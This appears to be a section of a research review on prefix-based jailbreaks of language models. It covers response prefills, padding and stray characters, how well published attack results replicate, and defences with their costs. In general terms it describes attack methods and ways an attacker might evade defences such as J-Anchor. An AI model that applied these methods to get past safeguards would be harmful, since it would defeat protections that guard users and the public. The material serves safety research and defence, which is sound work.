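A test may be too small to detect a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that a prefix has no effect on safety training. Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For a set of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, this was between 11 and 23 percentage points. In the example with 100 requests, it is about 11 points if about 15% of the requests change outcome between conditions. At that rate, detecting a five-point rise would take roughly 470 requests, or fewer if the researcher averaged repeated answers to each request.

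A researcher who claims that a prefix has no important effect should report how large an effect the data still allow. Kaplan's method takes the 90% confidence interval for the difference and finds the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains it. If the interval runs from −2 to +4 points, the range is ±4, which would rule out an effect of five points in either direction. Even a model that refuses all 100 requests after an essay could have a true failure rate of about 3% on requests of that kind.

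## Do published results hold up when others repeat them?

Repeating an experiment can reveal that its result depended on something the researchers overlooked or left out of the paper. Many reported jailbreak rates come out about the same when others rebuild the attack, although some of the answers counted as successes turn out to be useless. Among prefixes, only response prefills have a solid record of repetition by different groups.

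### Three ways to repeat a result

The simplest check is to rerun the original code on the same model and requests. If the rate of harmful responses is very different, either the published materials must lack something important, such as a software version or a setting, or the first result was partly luck. A matching rate is only modest support for the original result, because a rerun repeats any mistakes in the method, such as using a word list that counts gibberish as harmful.

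Rebuilding a method from its paper tests whether the idea works as described, not just whether one particular program does. A failure is ambiguous, because the paper may have omitted an important detail or the new version may contain a bug. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis rebuilt GCG, the suffix search, their version had almost no effect, and they suspected their own stopping rule.

Testing the claim on new models shows how widely it applies. If the effect does not appear in them, the original result may still be correct for the older models.

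### The translated requests that produced empty answers

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that GPT-4 would answer many harmful requests translated into languages with little training data. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers used Google Translate to translate AdvBench requests into twelve languages. With languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, they got harmful responses nearly half the time.

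Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the reported 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. The original paper had shown only the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. The full answers in the new attempt contained nothing usable about explosives. The 43% may still be the correct share of answers that were not refusals, but it does not show that GPT-4 gave real help.

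Souly and colleagues then built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with its own judge. The requests fall into six categories, including violence and disinformation, with at least 50 in each. Current models from the major providers refused all of them. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so the models' answers are easy to check.

The judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

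score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. An answer rated 4 and 2 scores 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no specific or convincing content.

To check the StrongREJECT judge, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a word list scored the answers 0.48 higher on average than the human raters did, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. The HarmBench classifier, released at about the same time, did almost as well as StrongREJECT.

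### Do jailbreaks make models less capable?

Souly and colleagues suspected that many answers were useless because the jailbreaks had made the models less capable. They tested this with 37 jailbreaks in two experiments where refusals could not affect the result. In one, they applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers such requests even without a jailbreak. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower answer quality.

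Two methods that use a second model to write the attack were exceptions, and got detailed, harmful answers. An attacker who could choose the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have averaged a score of at least 0.95 on each of the three safety-trained models in the main test.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) confirmed the loss of ability by a different method. They trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to mark, and then applied eight jailbreaks. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

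Jailbreaks reduce performance much less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The 2024 finding was therefore sound, but it would be unwise to count on jailbroken models performing poorly.

### How well the StrongREJECT judge has held up

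*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, the first with 400 answers and the second with 330. StrongREJECT ranked second on both, agreeing with the human labels on 89.5% and 93.0% of answers. JADES, a newer judge that breaks each request into smaller questions, reached 92.3% and 95.2%. The developers of JADES had also created the first set, but JADES ranked first on the second set as well.

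A StrongREJECT score depends on which model follows the scoring instructions. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and Mu used a version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed. Nguyen and colleagues, who used Qwen3-30B, warn that the original checks against human ratings do not automatically apply to a different model.

Researchers also use different cutoffs for StrongREJECT scores. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above zero as a safety failure, whereas Nguyen and colleagues require more than 0.5. An answer that scores 0.25 is a failure only under the first rule, so StrongREJECT rates from two papers may not be comparable.

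When Nguyen and colleagues tested translated requests, the word list and Qwen3-30B gave very different results, which fits the 2024 finding that answers to such requests are mostly useless. But the models they tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and may not have understood Zulu or Hmong, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-4.

### Rebuilding 30 attacks from their papers

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, worked on a larger scale, using AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks. The first agent reads a paper, including its appendices, and writes a detailed specification. A second agent turns the specification into a program. A third checks the program against the specification line by line and requests corrections, for a limited number of rounds. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other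 eight. A rebuild took 28 minutes on average.

The system then runs each attack under settings as close as possible to the paper's and calculates the gap

Δ = rebuilt attack success rate − reported attack success rate.

The mean gap was +0.26 percentage points, but positive and negative gaps cancel out. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20. Published rates for this kind of attack are therefore usually about right, though a rebuilt attack's rate can easily differ from the published one by five or ten points.

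If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for the cause and tried to repair the program. In the six hardest cases, this improved five of the attacks and reduced the mean gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points.

The near-perfect average agreement with the papers is partly a product of this procedure, which corrects only rates that are too low. Four attacks exceeded their reported rates by more than 10 points and got no such review. Raising six attacks by an average of 8.6 points adds about 1.7 points to the mean for all 30, so without the repairs the overall gap would have been roughly −1.5 points, which is still small.

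#### The details that papers leave out

Fang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfalls to missing implementation details: the exact structure of a prompt, the order of the steps, and what the program does when a step fails. Suppose an attack uses a helper model to rewrite each request, and the helper sometimes replies in the wrong format. A program that checks the format and retries will succeed more often than one that sends the faulty text to the target, but the paper may not mention the check.

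To measure how much the original code helps, the researchers rebuilt five attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original reports. The code added about 5 percentage points for a simple fixed-template attack but 48.6 for a complicated multi-turn one. The rebuilt versions could exceed the original rates partly because some retried more reliably. A higher rate is therefore not an exact confirmation of the original result, since a program that retries more often gives the attack more chances.

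One of the six hard cases, an attack called ISA, stayed at 56%, compared with 72% in its paper, even though its main steps already matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from differences in how the program formats messages, limits the length of answers and passes text between two rewriting steps. Such details matter especially in research on prefixes, because a single character in the chat template can change the result.

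Fang and colleagues could not match some of the original conditions. They had to replace one attack's helper model because its provider was no longer available. Three of the original papers used human judges, while the rebuilt versions used GPT-4o as the judge.

*Jailbreak Foundry* also shows that a published result can be reproducible without describing the current risk on a newer model. When rebuilt, DeepInception, an attack that wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded 42.0% of the time on GPT-4, almost the same as the 41.6% reported in its paper, but it never succeeded on GPT-5.1.

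### How far others have repeated each prefix result

None of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* is a response prefill, a stray character, padding or an ordinary passage, so the evidence for each kind of prefix has to come from separate studies.

| Prefix | Repetition by another group | Tests on recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Response prefill | Several, with different openings and models | Yes, mainly by one organisation |
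| Stray character | None found | None found |
| Padding tokens | None found | None found |
| Long ordinary passage | None found, and the closest tests mostly disagree | Yes, with little effect on most models |

#### Response prefill

Vega, Qi and Jiang, each working with colleagues, showed in 2023 and 2024 that prefills can produce harmful answers. Their experiments did not exactly repeat one another, so the rates are not comparable, but the effect appeared with different openings, models and judges. Kwon also found it with requests that can be innocent or harmful, such as how to get into a locked phone. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 62% of 24 such requests when asked directly and none after a prefill. This test was small and exploratory, and it was scored with a word list.

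For the largest recent models, the evidence comes mainly from FAR.AI, the institute behind the study of 50 models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request when asked directly, but gave harmful answers 99.6% of the time with a prefill that imitated a completed safety check. The attack also used the system message, so the prefill may not account for the whole effect. FAR.AI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. The institute's results agree with those of other groups on older models, but an independent test on a model of this size would be valuable.

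#### Stray characters

Lin and colleagues published their code and data, and anyone can download the models they used, so repeating the experiment should be easy. No other group appears to have published a replication. One would be most useful for the models with smaller rises, where the original result is less certain.

Other groups have found related effects. Jiang and colleagues weakened refusals by removing the chat template, and *Mind the Inconspicuous* did so by adding end-of-sequence tokens after the request. These results make it more plausible that a stray character matters, but neither paper tested one.

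#### Padding tokens

The evidence for padding is weaker, because Himelstein and colleagues reported its effect on refusals for only one model. They released their code too, but no one else seems to have repeated the experiment. They consider their finding consistent with the end-of-sequence token finding. *Mind the Inconspicuous* reports that padding tokens made an attack less successful, but the conditions were too different for this to contradict the padding result.

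#### Long ordinary passages

No direct repetition of *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* has turned up. Even a successful one would not confirm that any good essay weakens refusals, because Shah and colleagues used passages on the subject of each request and prompted the target model to base its response on the passage. A repetition would not test the effect of an essay on an unrelated subject without that instruction.

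Fu and colleagues came closer to that test when they put harmful requests inside ordinary books, and they found little or no effect on most of the 15 models they tested. The strongest claim is that an unrelated essay before the request can by itself stop a model from refusing. There seems to be no published positive result of this kind for others to repeat.

### What makes results hard to check

Companies can change a hosted model without telling its users. Souly and colleagues mention this as a problem for judges, so they also released a small judge that researchers can run on their own computers. The problem also affects target models. GPT-4 may have changed between the original translation experiment and Souly and colleagues' attempt to repeat it, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

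A company can also remove a feature that an experiment requires, as Anthropic did with prefills. A researcher who tries Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2024 prefill attack on the newest Claude models will get only an error message, which neither confirms nor refutes the original result.

Open-weight models avoid both problems, because a downloaded copy stays the same and the user controls the whole input. But the developer cannot repair copies that people already have, and even the next release may not fix a known weakness. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

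#### Withholding an attack

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine describe their prefill in general terms but do not print it. This avoids giving attackers a finished tool, but others can rebuild the attack only from a short description. The experience of *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that a version rebuilt this way might work much less well. If it failed, nobody could easily tell whether the original result was wrong. FAR.AI's stated policy is to report patchable weaknesses to developers and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community.

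Fang and colleagues published their code but acknowledged that it could make known attacks easier to misuse. Souly and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing requests with answers that are already easy to find. Publishing a model's answers to these requests adds little danger, but the requests are a weaker test of whether a model would help with rare and dangerous knowledge.

Researchers usually have less reason to keep non-instructional prefixes secret. A space or a fixed number of padding tokens is easy to describe exactly, and an ordinary essay contains nothing dangerous. If an essay did defeat a current model's refusals, the researcher should tell the developer before publishing it, but others can't check the claim until they can see the essay.

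### What an independent researcher should publish

An independent researcher can make a claim checkable by publishing:

- the full text of every prefix and control prefix, including those that had no effect
- the requests, or their numbers in a public set
- the exact model version and settings, with the dates of the tests for a hosted model
- every answer, including refusals, with dangerous details removed
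- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, and any human labels
- the code.

If a prefill is too dangerous to publish, the researcher can describe its type and length and offer the text to the developer and other safety researchers.

A paper should identify the exact version of the code it used, as *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* does for the StrongREJECT program, so readers can run the same version even if the program has since changed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating whether the success rate counts answers or requests, and how it changes with the number of tries. If an attack used a model to improve its prompts, the paper should report whether the same model judged the results.

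Even a small set of human labels is useful if it comes with the rule that the labellers followed. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people independently labelled the same 40 answers. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it legitimised harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled harm. The benchmark's developers used these disagreements to find unclear parts of their rule.

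Before publishing, the researcher could ask someone else to repeat the test on ten requests using only these files. If that person has to ask a question, it would suggest the files are missing something.

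## What protects models against prefixes, and at what cost?

A provider can keep some prefixes out of the model's input, and a developer can train the model to withstand others. Software can also check an answer while the model writes it or afterwards. Most of these defences have a drawback, usually that the model refuses more harmless requests or gives less helpful answers.

### Controlling the input

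Hosted services have the simplest defence, because their own software assembles the input.

| Control | What it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attention mask | Padding that the model would otherwise process | None |
| Template built by the server | Stray spaces after the assistant label, missing markers | Customers can't adapt the format |
| No customer text at the start of the answer | Response prefills | Less control over the answer's format |

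An essay gets past all three controls because it is ordinary text written where users are allowed to write. The second control is also fully effective only if the server treats markers typed by users as plain text. Several large services did not do this with end-of-sequence tokens.

An attacker who knows that a service blocks prefills can use prefix injection instead, but the model can decline it. Developers who used prefills for formatting need a substitute, such as structured outputs.

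Users of an open-weight model can ignore these controls, so the controls prevent accidents but not attacks. The developer's main remaining defence is training. *ChatBug* trained Vicuna on altered templates, which protected the model against those templates but made it less helpful.

### Training the model to return to a refusal

To make safety training reach beyond the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. The loss was

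L = 0.2 · E[−log P(r | x, h_1, …, h_k)] + 0.8 · E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where x is a harmful instruction, h_1 to h_k are the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, and r is a refusal. The second term keeps the model useful by training it to repeat its original answer y′ to a harmless instruction x′. In half the cases *k* was zero, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used only 256 harmful instructions.

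The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The training also helped against attacks it did not include. The success rate for GCG, the suffix search, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. Helpfulness fell slightly. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

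The openings in this test were shorter than the longest ones in training, so an attacker who knew about the defence could try a longer one. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested longer openings on a version of Gemma-2-9B given the same kind of training. After a harmful opening of 500 tokens, this version refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version almost never did.

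An attacker could also insert the harmful text partway through a refusal. Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal off at a random point and added the beginning of a harmful answer there. A Llama-2 model trained to recover from harmful openings gave harmful answers 18.4% to 34.3% of the time, depending on the length of the insertion, compared with 3.8% to 20.9% when the same text came at the start of the answer. The researchers then trained a model on these insertions, each time choosing from 32 positions the one where the model most favoured continuing the harmful text. This lowered the rate of harmful answers after insertions to between 2.7% and 5.9%, and the model resisted harmful text at the start of the answer about as well as before.

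The small loss of helpfulness on Llama-2 may not be typical. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compared several defences on five models. One of these defences was training on refusals that follow harmful openings. After this training, Llama-3-8B answered only 26% of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, down from 98%, and its MT-Bench conversation score fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Qwen2.5-14B still answered the harmless prompts, but its conversation score fell from 7.0 to 4.8. Gemma-2-9B lost nothing on either measure, but it gained little protection. The average success rate of six prompt-based jailbreaks against it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

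Fine-tuning the model for an ordinary purpose can also weaken the protection. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, 50 training steps on harmless instructions reduced the trained Gemma model's refusal rate after 100-token openings from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found that their model withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the original, but that fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

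Training data may not need to include harmful openings to protect a model against prefills. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* made models suppress harmful text at tokens 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. It also improved their resistance to prefills.

### Several independent refusal signals

A system is fail-closed if a fault makes it deny access, as when a lock stays shut in a power cut, and fail-open if a fault makes it grant access. Coalson and Hong argue that refusals in current models are fail-open, because removing one direction from the activations is often enough to stop a model from refusing. They propose giving a model several refusal signals that work independently.

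They do this over ten rounds of training. In each round they find the direction that currently has the strongest effect on refusal, then remove it and all the earlier ones from the activations:

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q span all the directions found so far. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while these directions are missing, so that it has to develop another way to refuse. On harmless requests, they leave the activations alone and keep the model's predictions close to the original ones.

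The six prompt-based jailbreaks succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average against the five trained models. Three of the attacks were adaptive, meaning the researchers optimised them against each defended model.

The method worked less well against prefills, which were not part of the training. With fixed openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the prefills' average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama-3-8B had a rate of 83.5% to 87.5%, which accounted for about 17 points of the 21.7% average.

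When the researchers removed all ten directions from Llama-3-8B's activations, the model still refused nearly every harmful request (the attack success rate was 1%). But a short prefill got it to comply most of the time. The prefill probably didn't work by suppressing those directions, which fits the view that the model was just continuing the prefilled text.

Training reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered, from 98% to 92% for Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 76% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 72% to 46% for Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning questions changed by less than one percentage point on every model.

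### Openings that make a model safer

Prefixes can also push a model towards refusing. In the clearest example, a five-word apology at the start of the answer made base models refuse almost everything.

Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, tested whether training with such phrases has a lasting effect. They took three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and fine-tuned them on 1,000 safety examples. None, a quarter, half or all of the examples had an introductory sentence promising careful, well-reasoned work. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, safely answered 60% of adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak when no examples had the sentence and 66% when half did. The smallest model did not improve on this test.

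These results are weak evidence for a defence. Each test used only about 200 requests, so chance could produce a difference of six points, and 66% was the best result from three proportions. The sentence's position is also unclear, because it comes before the request in the paper's formula but at the start of the answer in its explanation. Effects on coding and factual accuracy were slight or negative, though the largest model improved on school mathematics. Tomar and colleagues used fixed benchmarks, so they did not test attackers who knew about the training.

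### Checks while the model writes

A model that has started a harmful answer often still represents it internally as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses this in two ways. In the first, called rethinking, software pauses the answer at intervals, inserts the assistant label again and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If that branch contains a refusal, the software ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the branch and the answer continues. In the second, a linear probe uses the activations at the inserted label to classify the answer as harmful or not, without generating any text.

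The researchers compared both methods with two outside classifiers, using Gemma-2-9B and harmful openings of 500 tokens. The table also gives false alarms on XSTest and on MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions.

| Method | Harmful openings caught (AdvBench) | False alarms on XSTest | False alarms on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Linear probe | 100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
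| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |

Rethinking needs no access to activations, so the researchers could also test it on Claude Sonnet 4, which still accepted prefills. Without rethinking, the model refused less than 25% of the time when prefilled with 100 harmful tokens. With rethinking, it refused more than 95% of the time, even with 500 tokens. The prefills came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to be harmful, and nobody had written them to get past the checks.

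In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested both methods on newer models and found that they still stopped nearly all short prefills. But the measured refusal rate on harmless requests depended heavily on the judge. For Gemma 4 E4B, one judge counted 60.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts as refused with the probe, compared with 12.0% for the model alone. A second judge counted 12.8% with the probe and 9.2% for the model alone. The probe stops an answer partway through, so the judges may have disagreed about whether a truncated answer is a refusal.

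Their own method, J-Anchor, strengthens the refusal signal instead of stopping the answer. It measures the refusal and harm signals at the assistant label, before the model has processed any of the prefill. In simplified form, the correction at each later token *t* is

c_t = max(0, ρ · max(R₀, H₀) − R_t),

where R₀ and H₀ are the refusal and harm signals at the label, R_t is the current refusal signal, and ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. The software adds this amount to the activations along the refusal direction. A gate switches the method on only if the signals at the label are strong enough.

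With 500-token prefills on StrongREJECT requests, J-Anchor reduced the attack success rate from 91.7% to zero on Qwen3.5-4B and from 90.7% to 11.5% on Qwen3-8B. The rate also fell to zero on Gemma 4, but random directions lowered it to 0.3%, so disturbing the activations may have been enough for that model. J-Anchor added few refusals according to the first judge, though Gemma 4's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 12.0% to 16.0%. According to the second judge, Gemma 4 refused more harmless prompts with J-Anchor than with the probe (15.6% against 12.8%), the reverse of the first judge's ranking. Without the gate, the side effects were much larger, and Qwen3.5-4B's score on MATH-500 fell from 87% to 43%.

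Yang and colleagues optimised most of their additional attacks against the undefended model, so those attacks did not adapt to J-Anchor. One conversation attack did adapt, by responding to the defended model's answers. Combined with a 500-token prefill, it succeeded on 14 of 100 requests, compared with 89 without the defence. The gate never opened in 16 of the conversations, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer. An attacker who knew the design would therefore probably try to keep the early signals weak. Putting an essay before the request might do this, and J-Anchor would then set its target too low or not switch on at all.

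### Classifiers outside the model

A classifier that receives the user's message separately can recognise a harmful request regardless of any stray space, padding or prefill in the main model's input. It is more likely to miss a request scattered in fragments through a book. A very long essay might also make it less accurate, since such classifiers are usually language models themselves.

A classifier applied to the answer can catch harmful text regardless of which prefix produced it, but only once the model has written enough to classify. A prefill that just agrees to help reveals little on its own. A classifier applied only to the final answer will also miss harmful material in the reasoning, where prefilled reasoning models often put it.

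The comparison with the probe was a fairly easy test for classifiers, because they were given the request and 500 tokens of plainly harmful text. But Llama Guard 4 still missed about 5% of the AdvBench cases and wrongly flagged 13.2% of the MMLU questions. It wrongly flagged a much smaller share of XSTest, which shows that a classifier can do well on harmless prompts with alarming words and still block ordinary questions.

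Classifiers also take time. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, *Any-Depth Alignment* reports nearly half a second per check for an outside classifier and about 25 milliseconds for the probe. If the provider shows the answer as the model writes it and checks only at the end, the user may already have read the harmful part. Frequent checks reduce this risk but add to the delay. The probe can also let a few harmful tokens through.

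The openings in this comparison were not designed to fool the classifiers, so the results provide little evidence of how well a classifier would work against an attacker who knows which one a service uses. Someone who runs an open-weight model can easily leave out the classifier or switch off rethinking, the probe or J-Anchor.
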